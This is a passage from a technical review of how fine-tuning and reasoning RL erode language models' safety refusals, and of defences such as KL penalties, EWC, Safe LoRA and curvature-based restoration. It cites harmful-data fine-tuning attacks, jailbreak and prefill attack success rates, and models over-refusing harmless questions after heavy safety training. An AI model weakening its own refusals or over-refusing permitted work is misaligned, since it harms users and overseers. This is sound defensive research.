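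With limits of 0.1 and 0.9, a batch with a risk score of 0.95 gets a KL weight of 0.86, and one with a score of 0.05 gets 0.14. The classifier is a logistic regression on the reference model's activations at the last token of the prompt, so it can score a prompt before the model writes anything. It separated harmful from harmless prompts with an area under the ROC curve above 0.9 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

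The main test used 20 passes over 300 harmful examples. Plain fine-tuning raised the attack success rate to about 97 per cent in all five models, while adaptive KL held it between 1.7 and 9.1 per cent, close to the original rates. With Lisa, it rose to between 63 and 69 per cent. But when every example is harmful, every batch should get a high score, so adaptive KL acts as a strong fixed penalty. The test therefore shows that a strong KL penalty can stop a model from learning harmful data, which is useful to a company that accepts customers' uploads, but it provides little evidence that adapting the penalty helps.

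The method looks less suited to ordinary capability training. Goel and colleagues compute KL on the fine-tuning data, and in a run on mathematics the risk score should be low for nearly every batch. The penalty would then stay near its minimum, where it barely interferes with learning but does little to stop harmless data from gradually weakening the model's refusals.

### What each method costs for a 70-billion-parameter model

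None of these studies used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, but we can roughly estimate the memory needed at 70 billion. One copy of the weights, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes 140 gigabytes. Full fine-tuning with Adam commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and running averages, or 1,120 gigabytes, so each extra copy of the weights adds an eighth.

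The usual estimate is that running a token through a model takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. Running the reference model on every training token therefore adds about a third to the computation. The increase is proportionally smaller in RL, because the total also includes generating answers with the current model.

| Method | Extra storage | Extra computation | Safety data |
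|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal L2 | $\theta^*$, 140 GB | Negligible | None |
| EWC | $\theta^*$ and $F$, 280 GB | Negligible per step, plus gradients for each safety response beforehand | Once |
| Safe LoRA | Base and aligned weights on disk, 280 GB | A short edit after training | Only to choose the threshold |
| KL on training prompts | Reference model, 140 GB | Up to a third more | None |
| KL on safety prompts, 5% of the data | Reference model, 140 GB | About 7% more | Throughout |
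| DER, 5% of the data | Stored logits, a few GB | About 5% more | Throughout |

The weight penalties take little compute because the work depends on the number of parameters, not the number of tokens. Evaluating the EWC penalty once takes a few operations per parameter, about as much as training on a single token, and a training step may cover a million tokens. The figure for DER assumes 250 responses of 100 tokens each and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which gives 6.4 gigabytes of logits.

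LoRA removes most of the difference in memory. The frozen weights are already $\theta^*$, so a proximal penalty needs no second copy. KL needs none either, because switching off the LoRA correction restores the reference model, as Kaczér and colleagues point out. EWC benefits less, because importance weights for the merged change take as much space as the matrices that LoRA adapts, up to 140 gigabytes. Estimating importance for the small factors $A$ and $B$ instead would save that space. But at the usual starting point $B$ is zero, which makes the gradient for $A$ zero too, so every entry of $A$ would get zero importance and could move without penalty.

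A developer who fine-tunes with LoRA therefore has little reason to prefer a weight anchor for its memory or computation savings. In full-parameter training, the savings are modest compared with a KL penalty on a small set of safety prompts. The larger practical difference is that a proximal penalty needs no safety prompts, while the methods that protected refusals best needed a few hundred at most, which a developer who has just finished safety training already has.

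## Whether safety has parameters or directions of its own

EWC, Safe LoRA and their relatives restrain some changes to the weights more than others, which only makes sense if some parameters or directions matter more to safety than the rest. To call them "safety-critical" can mean any of four things:

1. Changing these parameters harms safety.
2. Changing the other parameters does not.
3. These parameters serve safety and little else.
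4. They stay the same during training.

Anchoring a chosen set of parameters is pointless if changing them doesn't harm safety, and insufficient if changing other parameters also does. If the chosen parameters also serve other skills, the anchor hinders those skills. If different parameters become important for safety during training, an anchor computed at $\theta^*$ protects the wrong ones.

### Removing weights and freezing them

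Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found that safety depends on a small share of a model's weights. According to Springer and colleagues' summary, removing a particular 3 per cent of the weights made safety collapse, while removing a random 3 per cent had a negligible effect. This is good evidence that changing certain weights harms safety, but it does not show that changing the others is harmless, or that a developer could therefore freeze the critical weights and train the rest freely.

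Wei and colleagues found that freezing does not work against fine-tuning attacks. The two-parameter model shows how both findings can be true. With the aligned weights $(0,4)$, the model refuses the harmful prompt $(-0.5,1)$ with probability 0.98. Setting $w_2$ to zero lowers this to 0.5, while setting $w_1$ to zero changes nothing because it is already zero. A removal test therefore marks $w_2$ as critical and $w_1$ as irrelevant. But if a developer freezes $w_2$ and training raises $w_1$ to 8, the refusal probability still falls to 0.5. The test identifies the weights the model relies on now, but training can change refusals through weights that previously had no effect.

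Training on harmful data seems to find such routes easily. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that this training succeeded consistently even when each update was confined to a single, randomly chosen direction, which suggests that harmful directions are widespread. Harmless data does not reward updates along these routes, so they are a bigger problem for a company that accepts customers' uploads than for a developer who trains on mathematics. Evidence on freezing is also mixed. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites two later projects in which freezing selected neurons or layers preserved safety during fine-tuning.

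### Do different safety prompts pick out the same weights?

If a model has a definite set of safety-critical parameters, different collections of harmful requests should lead to the same set. Li and colleagues tested this with several published methods for finding such parameters. SNIP scores each weight by its effect on the loss, and Wanda by its effect on a layer's output. SafeNeuron scores whole rows and columns of a weight matrix, and NLSR scores entries of LoRA matrices. The researchers ran each method on ten datasets and divided the number of parameters selected in all ten runs by the number selected in at least one. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. They then removed the parameters that the same method selected for ordinary instructions and measured the overlap again.

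| Method | Overlap across ten datasets | Without parameters used for ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover three or four models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several thresholds. The researchers could not reproduce another method, SafeLayer, which looks for a block of consecutive layers.

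They conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region. The overlap scores are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the measure is strict. Suppose each of ten datasets selects 100 weights, of which 80 are the same every time and 20 are unique to that dataset. The ten runs then agree on 80 weights out of 280, an overlap of 0.29, even though any two runs share 80 per cent of their selections. Ten random selections of 1 per cent of the weights would have practically no overlap. If half of the 80 common weights also matter for ordinary instructions, removing them leaves 40 out of 240, or 0.17. SNIP's lowest scores on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 0.29 before such a removal and 0.17 to 0.18 after it, would fit a common core of weights, much of which also serves purposes other than safety.

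The choice of prompts does affect which weights are selected, though. Nine of the datasets came from one source and had nearly the same mix of topics. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding the last of these nine lowered the overlap by 3.3 per cent, while adding the tenth dataset, from a different source, lowered it by 23.7 per cent. When each dataset covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, SNIP and Wanda selected more similar weights for more similar topics. The same probably applies to EWC, which estimates importance much as SNIP does. Li and colleagues did not test whether freezing the weights selected with one dataset would protect refusals on another.

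### Useful and harmful updates use the same directions

Even if no single weight is specific to safety, a direction could be, since a direction can combine small changes to many weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they computed the alignment matrix and ranked its output directions by how strongly alignment training had changed them. They did the same for models they had safety-tuned themselves.

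They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 mathematics problems, on 4,000 harmful answers, or on a mixture that was 20 per cent harmful. From each update, they kept only the part along the top alignment directions or, as a control, the part along an equal number of random directions. They measured usefulness by GSM8K accuracy and had GPT-4o-mini rate answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

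If the top directions were specific to safety, a harmful update should lie along them more than a useful one does. It did not. The share of an update's squared length that survived the projection grew in proportion to the number of directions kept, for both kinds of update and for random directions as well. The top directions did affect behaviour more, however. The results for the mixture, with half of the directions kept, were:

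| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Top half | Random half | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 47% | 55% | 52% | 60% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.68 | 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | Accuracy | 61% | 65% | 64% | 73% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.57 | 1.99 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Accuracy | 74% | 75% | 75% | 81% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.48 | 1.96 |

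In the two smaller models, the top half preserved more of both the new skill and the harm than the random half did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along these directions has a large effect, whether good or bad. In the largest model, the top half preserved more of the harm but no more of the skill. The differences are small, but they all go against Safe LoRA's premise that movement along the alignment directions is safe.

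Deleting the top directions reduced accuracy faster than deleting random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate, so it did not separate harm from skill either.

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether the safety directions could lie outside the top of the alignment matrix. They compared the main directions of three updates: the useful one, the harmful one, and the alignment update in reverse. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own directions, the harmful update and reversed alignment should have overlapped most, because both make a model less safe. In the safety-tuned models, the useful update overlapped more with the safety update than the harmful one did. Results were similar for a model safety-tuned with direct preference optimisation.

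These tests concern the output side of each weight matrix, and safety could be separate on the input side. In the two-parameter model, for example, mathematics and refusals differ only in their inputs. GuardSpace restricts the input side, and it preserved refusals while the model learned mathematics.

Ponkshe and colleagues partly address this possibility by comparing activations. Harmful and useful prompts produced activations with largely the same main directions, meaning those along which activations vary most. The directions for two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those for useful prompts. But a direction with little variation can still distinguish the prompts. The linear classifier that Goel and colleagues trained on activations separated harmful from harmless prompts well, so the models do represent the difference, even if it accounts for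 little of the variation in their activations.

An anchor may work even if no directions serve only safety, as long as the new task can be learned without the directions it protects. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that gradients on safety examples lie mostly in a few directions (in Llama, ten of them hold 85 per cent of the squared length), while gradients for tasks such as mathematics and code spread over many. A task with many useful directions can probably do without a few of them and still be learned well. This would explain how SaLoRA and GuardSpace can restrict updates without reducing accuracy, although the directions they protect are unlikely to be exclusive to safety.

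### Does separability depend on how safety was trained in?

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They added to models' existing safety by training the models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts (written to get round refusals) paired with safe answers, and compared full-parameter training with LoRA. MMLU tests general knowledge, and MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

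| Model | Measure | Before | Full-parameter | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success rate, WildJailbreak | 40.05% | 0.05% | 7.80% |
| | MMLU | 70.4% | 67.2% | 69.5% |
| | MATH-500 | 71.2% | 60.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success rate, WildJailbreak | 18.30% | 0.05% | 0.45% |
| | MMLU | 54.5% | 9.3% | 53.5% |
| | MATH-500 | 45.8% | 32.6% | 45.6% |

LoRA made both models much safer with almost no loss of their other abilities. Full-parameter training greatly reduced those abilities, at least partly because the models began to refuse harmless questions. LoRA may have preserved Qwen's abilities better because it trained the model less strongly, since more attacks succeeded than after full-parameter training. Llama was about equally safe after either method, so weaker training is a less likely explanation for that model.

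Mou and colleagues attribute the result to geometry. They report that LoRA puts safety into a few directions nearly perpendicular to the main directions of the original weights, and that full-parameter training does not. Some of this would happen by chance. If the main directions are the top 100 of 4,096, a random direction has on average only 2.4 per cent of its squared length along them. LoRA updates trained on code or finance were less perpendicular to the original weights than the safety update and did more damage to general ability, which is better evidence that safety is special.

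Both groups can be right, because they compare safety with different things. Mou and colleagues ask whether adding safety disturbs the skills already in the original weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues ask whether later training moves the weights along the directions that safety training used. A safety update could leave existing skills intact and still use directions that later training changes. Weight anchors have to work during later training, so the results from Ponkshe and colleagues are more relevant to them.

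It is still unclear whether the training method matters. Ponkshe and colleagues found the same pattern after the companies' own alignment training, after supervised safety tuning and after preference optimisation, so the choice of objective seems to matter little. Mou and colleagues show that restricting safety training to a low rank affects existing skills, but they followed it only with further safety training, not with training on mathematics or code. A direct test would safety-train one copy of a model with LoRA and another with full-parameter training until both refuse equally often. It would then train both on the same capability data to the same accuracy and compare their refusals.

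LoRA would have a practical advantage even if the refusals eroded equally. The safety correction is a separate matrix, so a developer could set it aside during capability training and add it back afterwards. The correction might then fit the changed weights less well, but neither project tested this.

### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning only suppresses safe behaviour, so a small correction afterwards might restore it without undoing the new skill. They computed a model's loss on each of 330 harmful examples before and after fine-tuning, and correlated the two sets of losses. Across three models and both LoRA and full fine-tuning, the correlations were between 0.85 and 0.99. On other kinds of data, such as code and medical questions, they ranged from −0.47 to 0.86.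 Bach and colleagues infer that safety occupies its own region of the loss landscape, which fine-tuning leaves mostly intact.

The correlation cannot support this, because it does not track refusals. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 0.994 after fine-tuning had made the model unsafe and 0.996 after restoration. Shifting all the losses equally also leaves a correlation unchanged, so the model could become more willing to answer every harmful request without lowering the correlation. The dataset consists of harmful requests, and the loss formula covers the whole input, so the losses may mostly reflect how predictable the wording of the requests is.

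The restoration itself worked well. The method takes a step that raises the loss on harmful examples while avoiding directions in which the loss on the fine-tuning task is sharply curved:

$$\Delta\theta = H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harmful}}$$

Here $H_{\text{retain}}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss. If two directions have equal gradients but the curvature is 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second, the step is 100 times longer in the second. Bach and colleagues approximate $H^{-1}_{\text{retain}}$, apply it to the LoRA parameters only, and repeat the procedure three times.

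| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Harmful responses | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| | Loss on fine-tuning task | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| | GSM8K | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Harmful responses | 0% | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| | Loss on fine-tuning task | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| | GSM8K | 76.4% | 60.2% | 75.1% |

On Llama-3.1, Safe LoRA left 11.0 per cent of responses harmful and SaLoRA left 8.1 per cent. The method restored safety less completely after full fine-tuning, cutting harmful responses from 42.0 to 10.5 per cent on Llama-3.1 and from 52.0 to 22.5 per cent on Llama-2. The LoRA-trained Llama-3.1 also remained vulnerable when an attacker wrote the first few words of a harmful answer for it. This attack succeeded 63.0 per cent of the time after restoration, compared with 78.4 per cent without it and 47.4 per cent on the original model.

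A modest change can recover most refusals and keep most of what the model learned, but the results do not show that the change followed directions specific to safety. Each step also shrinks the LoRA parameters slightly toward zero, which moves the merged model back toward the aligned weights. If this partly reversed the fine-tuning, that would explain why Qwen's GSM8K score returned almost to its original value. It would also fit the finding that Bach and colleagues' method had the best safety with the smallest rise in loss on harmful content. A method that simply raises this loss took it to 44.0 and still left 22 per cent of responses harmful. Shrinking the LoRA correction by the same amount without the curvature step would show how much each contributes.

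### How training could bend into sensitive directions

An anchor computed at the start of training also depends on the sensitive directions staying where they were. Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning harms safety even when its first steps avoid those directions altogether. Let $F$ be the Fisher matrix for refusals at $\theta^*$, $P$ the projector onto its leading $d$ eigenvectors, and $g(\theta)$ the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. Their argument has three conditions:

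1. Nearly all the sensitivity lies in a few directions. The first $d$ eigenvalues of $F$ are at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. The first step avoids those directions, so $\|P\,g(\theta^*)\| \le \varepsilon$.
3. The fine-tuning loss curves toward them. With $\nabla g$ as the matrix of second derivatives of that loss, $\|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g(\theta^*)\,g(\theta^*)\| \ge \gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

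The theory treats training as a continuous flow down the gradient, $\dot\theta = -g(\theta)$. After a short time $t$, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g(\theta^*) + \frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g(\theta^*)\,g(\theta^*) + O(t^3)$$

The second condition keeps the first term almost entirely out of the sensitive directions, but the third condition gives the next term a component in them. Drift into the sensitive directions therefore grows as $t^2$. By the Fisher expansion, the loss of refusals grows as the square of this drift, and so as $t^4$.

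The two-parameter model with the harmful prompt $(0,1)$ illustrates this. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is $-w_1 + w_1(w_2-4)$. At the aligned weights $(0,4)$, only raising $w_1$ reduces the loss, so the first step does not affect refusals. Once $w_1$ has risen, lowering $w_2$ also reduces the loss. By $t = 0.2$, $w_2$ has fallen by 0.020, and by $t = 0.4$ it has fallen by 0.081. Doubling the time multiplies the drift in $w_2$ by about 4 and the loss of refusals by about 16.

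This is a plausible way for harmless training to erode refusals, but the three conditions are not enough to guarantee it. Suppose the score that $\sigma$ turns into a refusal probability is $w_2 + w_1^2/2$ instead of $w_2$. The Fisher matrix at the aligned weights and the training path stay the same, so all three conditions still hold. At $t = 1$, $w_2$ has fallen by 0.54, but the rise in $w_1$ more than offsets this, and the refusal probability goes from 0.982 to 0.984. The proof of the $t^4$ law does not rule this out, because it leaves an error term of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. An appendix allows the sensitive directions to rotate during training but requires the drift to outweigh the rotation, and in this example it does not.

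### Fixed projections and rotating directions

Springer and colleagues say that null-space projections give only temporary protection, because curvature bends training back into the sensitive directions. Their drift theorem does not show this, since it applies to unrestricted training. If a developer removes the sensitive part of every update, so that $\dot\theta = -(I-P)\,g(\theta)$, the weights never move along the protected directions, and $P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)$ stays at zero however the loss curves. In the example, $w_2$ stays at 4.

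The remaining risk is that other directions become sensitive as the weights move. Let the refusal score be $w_2 - w_1^2/2$, which again has the same Fisher matrix at the start. With $w_2$ frozen, $w_1$ rises steadily, and the refusal probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88 by the time $w_1$ reaches 2. The early loss of refusals again grows as $t^4$, but now it comes only from the rotation of the sensitive directions. A method that fixes a few directions in advance, as SaLoRA does, cannot rule this out.

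The appendix also gives a bound on how fast the rotation can happen:

$$\|P(\theta)-P(\theta^*)\| \le \frac{2L_F}{\Lambda}\,\|\theta-\theta^*\|$$

$L_F$ limits how quickly the Fisher matrix changes as the weights move, and $\Lambda$ is the gap between the smallest protected eigenvalue and the largest unprotected one. The bound is proportional to the distance the weights move, so it helps to combine a projection with a proximal penalty or a low learning rate, which keep that distance small. It also helps to put the boundary of the protected set where the eigenvalues drop sharply, because that makes $\Lambda$ larger. Nobody seems to have measured $L_F$ for refusals in a large model, so the bound can't yet be used to calculate how far the weights can safely move.

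### What the experiments measured

The experiments by Springer and colleagues only partly support the condition about a few sensitive directions. They found that the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix fall off steeply, but they used only 100 safe answers, which give 100 gradients, so at most 100 of the estimate's 4,096 eigenvalues could be nonzero for any model. The fall within the first 100 is informative, but repeating the estimate with several thousand answers would show whether the number of sensitive directions stays small. Fisher matrices for neural networks often have a few dominant eigenvalues, so running the same estimate on harmless answers would help show whether the pattern is specific to safety.

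Harm also followed fine-tuning less regularly than the paper's word "inevitable" suggests. Training on 100 GSM8K problems raised the harmfulness score of Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to 3.42 with full fine-tuning and to 3.63 with LoRA. The same problems raised the score of Llama-3.2-3B only from 1.11 to 1.38 with full fine-tuning, and with LoRA it was 1.10. Qwen's learning rate was twice as high, which may account for some of the difference. Springer and colleagues suggest that their Fisher-based score did not track harm clearly under LoRA because LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which makes a Fisher matrix computed before training less reliable.

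They did not measure the $t^4$ growth or $\gamma$. All their measurements compare models before and after training, and they describe the necessary second derivatives as too expensive to compute. But $\gamma$ needs only the product $\nabla g(\theta^*)\,g(\theta^*)$, which a developer can estimate from two gradients:

$$\nabla g(\theta^*)\,g(\theta^*) \approx \frac{g\big(\theta^*+h\,g(\theta^*)\big)-g(\theta^*)}{h}$$

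with a small $h$. The growth law is also easy to test. A developer could save the model at many points early in training and measure KL divergence from the reference model on safety prompts. If the divergence grows 16-fold when training time doubles, the theory is probably right about the cause. If it grows fourfold, training moved along the sensitive directions from the first step, and a fixed projection would remove most of the damage. Noise from small batches would produce a random walk, in which the divergence merely doubles. Springer and colleagues cite reports of refusals dropping sharply within five gradient steps, but such an early drop fits direct overlap at least as well, since $t^4$ growth starts very slowly.

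Direct evidence about rotation is also missing. Bach and colleagues plotted the loss on harmful content around Llama-3 8B before and after full fine-tuning, and found that the pattern of curvature differed by only 1.46 per cent, against 20.37 per cent for general instructions. The plots could look alike even if the sensitive directions had rotated, because each plot covers only two directions, and the researchers describe generating those separately for each model. Computing the Fisher matrix on the same safety prompts at several checkpoints, and comparing its leading eigenvectors with those at $\theta^*$, would measure the rotation directly.

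## What large-scale reasoning RL does to weight anchors

Researchers have tested weight anchors almost entirely in supervised fine-tuning, usually on a few hundred to some tens of thousands of examples. The case for using an anchor in large-scale reasoning RL therefore rests on four premises:

1. Reasoning RL erodes safety enough to justify an anchor.
2. RL changes the weights in much the same way as supervised fine-tuning does.
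3. The model can still earn a high reward while the anchor restrains it.
4. The parameters that matter for short refusals in chat also control safety when the model reasons at length before answering.

### Does reasoning RL erode refusals?

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence that reasoning RL does not make models less safe, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters before and after RL on mathematics or code. They trained three of the models themselves, with early stopping, and took three from other developers. The training data for their own models was GSM8K according to the main text, but the harder MATH set according to the appendix. A classifier judged each model's answers to 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets, including 1,000 from BeaverTails. On average, RL lowered the share of harmful answers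 by 3.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples raised it by 24.8 points.

The average for RL hides a difference between starting models. Pooling the five sets in proportion to their size reproduces both of the paper's averages, and it shows that the whole decrease comes from two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model had little safety training to lose. It gave harmful answers 59.8 per cent of the time before RL, and 51.1 and 39.4 per cent of the time after the two runs. In the other four runs the share rose by 2.4 points on average. The runs that started from a safety-trained model are the ones that matter for anchoring:

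| Aligned model | Further training | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 14.5% → 16.9% | 10.0% → 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, code | 14.5% → 15.2% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 9.8% → 13.8% | 13.3% → 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.8% → 25.0% | 13.3% → 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.8% → 44.1% | 13.3% → 53.3% |

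Most of the 32-billion-parameter model's increase came from BeaverTails, where the share rose from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent. That is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. RL still did far less damage than supervised training, but the comparison is not fair because the models were not matched on what they had learned, and RL taught them far less. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the larger RL model gained one problem and OpenThinker gained fourteen. Scores on MATH500 rose by 0.6 points for the larger RL model and fell by 1 point for the smaller one.

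Cho and colleagues also offer a proof that RL preserves safety. Let $z$ be the course that an answer takes, $g(z)$ its chance of being correct and $s(z)$ its chance of being safe. With an output KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible model multiplies the reference model's probability for each course by $w(z) = e^{g(z)/\beta}$ and rescales. The average safety then changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(s(z),\,w(z)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[w(z)\big]}$$

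If safety and correctness are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. The result depends on that assumption, and small departures from it matter when $\beta$ is small. Suppose the reference model chooses equally often between a safe course that succeeds half the time and an unsafe one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The best model takes the safe course only 27 per cent of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, and almost never with $\beta = 0.001$, the value used in the 32-billion-parameter run.

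When independence fails, the paper bounds the change in the safety rate by the square root of the χ² divergence between the two models. With a $\beta$ this small and a reference model that is right half the time, the bound is about 1, which is uninformative because a safety rate cannot change by more than 1.

A more basic problem is that the proof optimizes the distribution of answers for each prompt separately. Harmful requests earn no reward, so in the proof the answers to them don't change. But a real network answers every prompt with the same weights, which is how harmless training erodes refusals, and the proof leaves this out.

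Short runs are also weak evidence about long ones. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for over 8,000 steps, whereas Cho and colleagues stopped their runs early, with little change in mathematics scores. If the loss of refusals grows as the fourth power of training time, as Springer and colleagues predict, a run one tenth as long would show one ten-thousandth of the loss. Olmo 3 is more reassuring because its 7-billion-parameter model gained three points on safety during RL, but its RL prompts included general chat as well as mathematics and code.

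### Most of the reported damage comes from imitation

Several research groups have found that reasoning training makes models less safe, but their clearest results come from supervised training. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight models on mathematics problems with written solutions. The share of harmful answers rose by about 5 percentage points on average after GSM8K, and by about 1 point after each of two other sets. As a control, they trained the models on the same problems but only to copy parts of the text. The share then fell by 0.05 points, so exposure to mathematical wording does not explain the rise. The rise evidently came at least partly from what the models learned from the worked solutions.

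The effect also depends on the model. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples written by a DeepSeek model. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct went from fulfilling 10.0 per cent of harmful requests to 20.3 per cent, and the 7-billion-parameter version went from 13.3 to 25.3 per cent. The researchers looked for cases in which safety fell while reasoning held steady or improved. They found none in two runs on the 14-billion-parameter version, or in runs on a Gemma and a Ministral model similar in size to the smallest Qwen.

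Many well-known "reasoning models" never went through RL. Their developers used distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studies four open models, three of them distilled. One of those three is Qwen3-8B, which was trained without the RL stages its teacher went through. DeepSeek-R1, the teacher of other distilled models, had a second round of RL that rewarded safety, but there is no record of equivalent training for its students. If such a student answers harmful requests, the likely causes are imitation and missing safety training.

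Still, RL does seem to make models more likely to answer. Tu and colleagues counted the factual questions that models left unanswered. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 left 2,492, compared with 76 for a distilled model of that size and 63 for one trained with RL. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model left 480, and R1 left 81. Declining to guess is different from refusing to help with a crime, but a reward for correct answers encourages neither. *Self-Jailbreaking*, a 2025 paper on models that reason their way into complying, also finds more compliance after harmless reasoning training, and reports that a small amount of safety reasoning data largely fixes the problem.

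The reward probably matters more than the use of RL itself. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), RL with a safety reward made a distilled 7-billion-parameter model safer and slightly better at reasoning. So reasoning RL without a safety reward may erode refusals, but the measured erosion in short runs is a few percentage points. Developers would have to measure refusals at checkpoints during a long run to find out whether it needs an anchor.

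### Sparse updates, and how rounding exaggerates them

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after RL and found that RL left 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights unchanged. The figure was 86 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. RL's changes were spread over nearly all layers and matrices, except for the normalisation layers, which hardly changed.

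They attribute the sparsity mainly to the model learning from its own, already likely answers in RL, which *RL's Razor* also gives as the cause of milder forgetting. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers also produced sparse updates, leaving 91 per cent of the weights unchanged in one run. The output KL penalty made almost no difference, as 69.8 per cent of the weights stayed the same with it and 68.8 per cent without it.

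But whether a weight counts as "unchanged" depends on the precision of the comparison. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight stored as 0.02 has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted any difference up to 0.00001 as no change. Neighbouring values near 0.001 are closer together than that, so some real changes went uncounted.

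Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement in *The Path Not Taken* with a tolerance that scales with each weight, and found that RL left between 36 and 92 per cent of weights unchanged. The two lowest figures, 38.4 and 36.3 per cent, come from versions of ProRL, the method of prolonged RL. Three other RL runs from the same starting model left 45 to 54 per cent unchanged. Longer training may account for the difference, though ProRL also used more varied data. When the researchers raised the learning rate so that more changes exceeded the rounding threshold, most of the sparsity disappeared. They conclude that many of the "unchanged" weights had received updates too small to survive rounding.

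However, rounding does not explain which weights visibly change. Five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer's query matrix, 58 per cent of the weights changed in either of two runs were changed in both, against 43 per cent expected by chance. The changes tended to avoid principal weights, the entries that are largest when a matrix is rebuilt from only its strongest directions. RL rotated those directions little and barely changed the singular values, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also scrambled the internal arrangement of two layers without changing what the network computes, and in those layers the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance. This is good evidence that the structure of the pretrained weights steers the updates.

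Their explanation starts from the size of each RL step. If one step changes the outputs by a KL divergence of at most $K$, and the Fisher information is at least $\mu$ in every direction the step can take, then approximately

$$\|\Delta\theta\| \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

With $K = 0.0001$, a direction with $\mu = 0.02$ allows a move of up to 0.1, while one with $\mu = 0.0002$ allows a move of up to 1. The weights can therefore move far while the outputs change little, if they move in directions that barely affect the outputs. RL seems to move the weights more in such directions. Like clipping, the limit applies only to each step and only on the training prompts, so it does not protect refusals.

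### What each anchor would do to such an update

A proximal L2 penalty does not distinguish sparse changes from dense ones with the same squared distance. In a 7-billion-parameter model, moving a fifth of the weights by 0.0001 gives a squared distance of 14, and so does moving all of them by 0.000045. A coefficient that suits supervised fine-tuning may also be far too weak for RL, because the pull is proportional to the weight changes, which are much smaller in RL. If the software computes $\theta-\theta^*$ from bfloat16 copies, a third or more of the differences come out as zero, and the penalty has no effect on those weights even if small updates are accumulating in a more precise copy. The software should therefore compute the penalty from 32-bit weights.

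If RL changes weights that have little effect on outputs, and those weights also have little Fisher information on safety prompts, then the EWC penalty on an RL update is close to zero. A small penalty would not show that refusals are secure, because Fisher information is also small wherever the model refuses with confidence. A long run could therefore move the weights far enough to overturn those refusals before the penalty grew large. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues did not measure sensitivity on safety prompts, and used principal weights as a stand-in for sensitive ones because calculating curvature over long answers takes too much compute. Estimating $F$ from a few hundred refusals and checking whether RL avoids the weights with the largest entries would take little compute and resolve much of this uncertainty.

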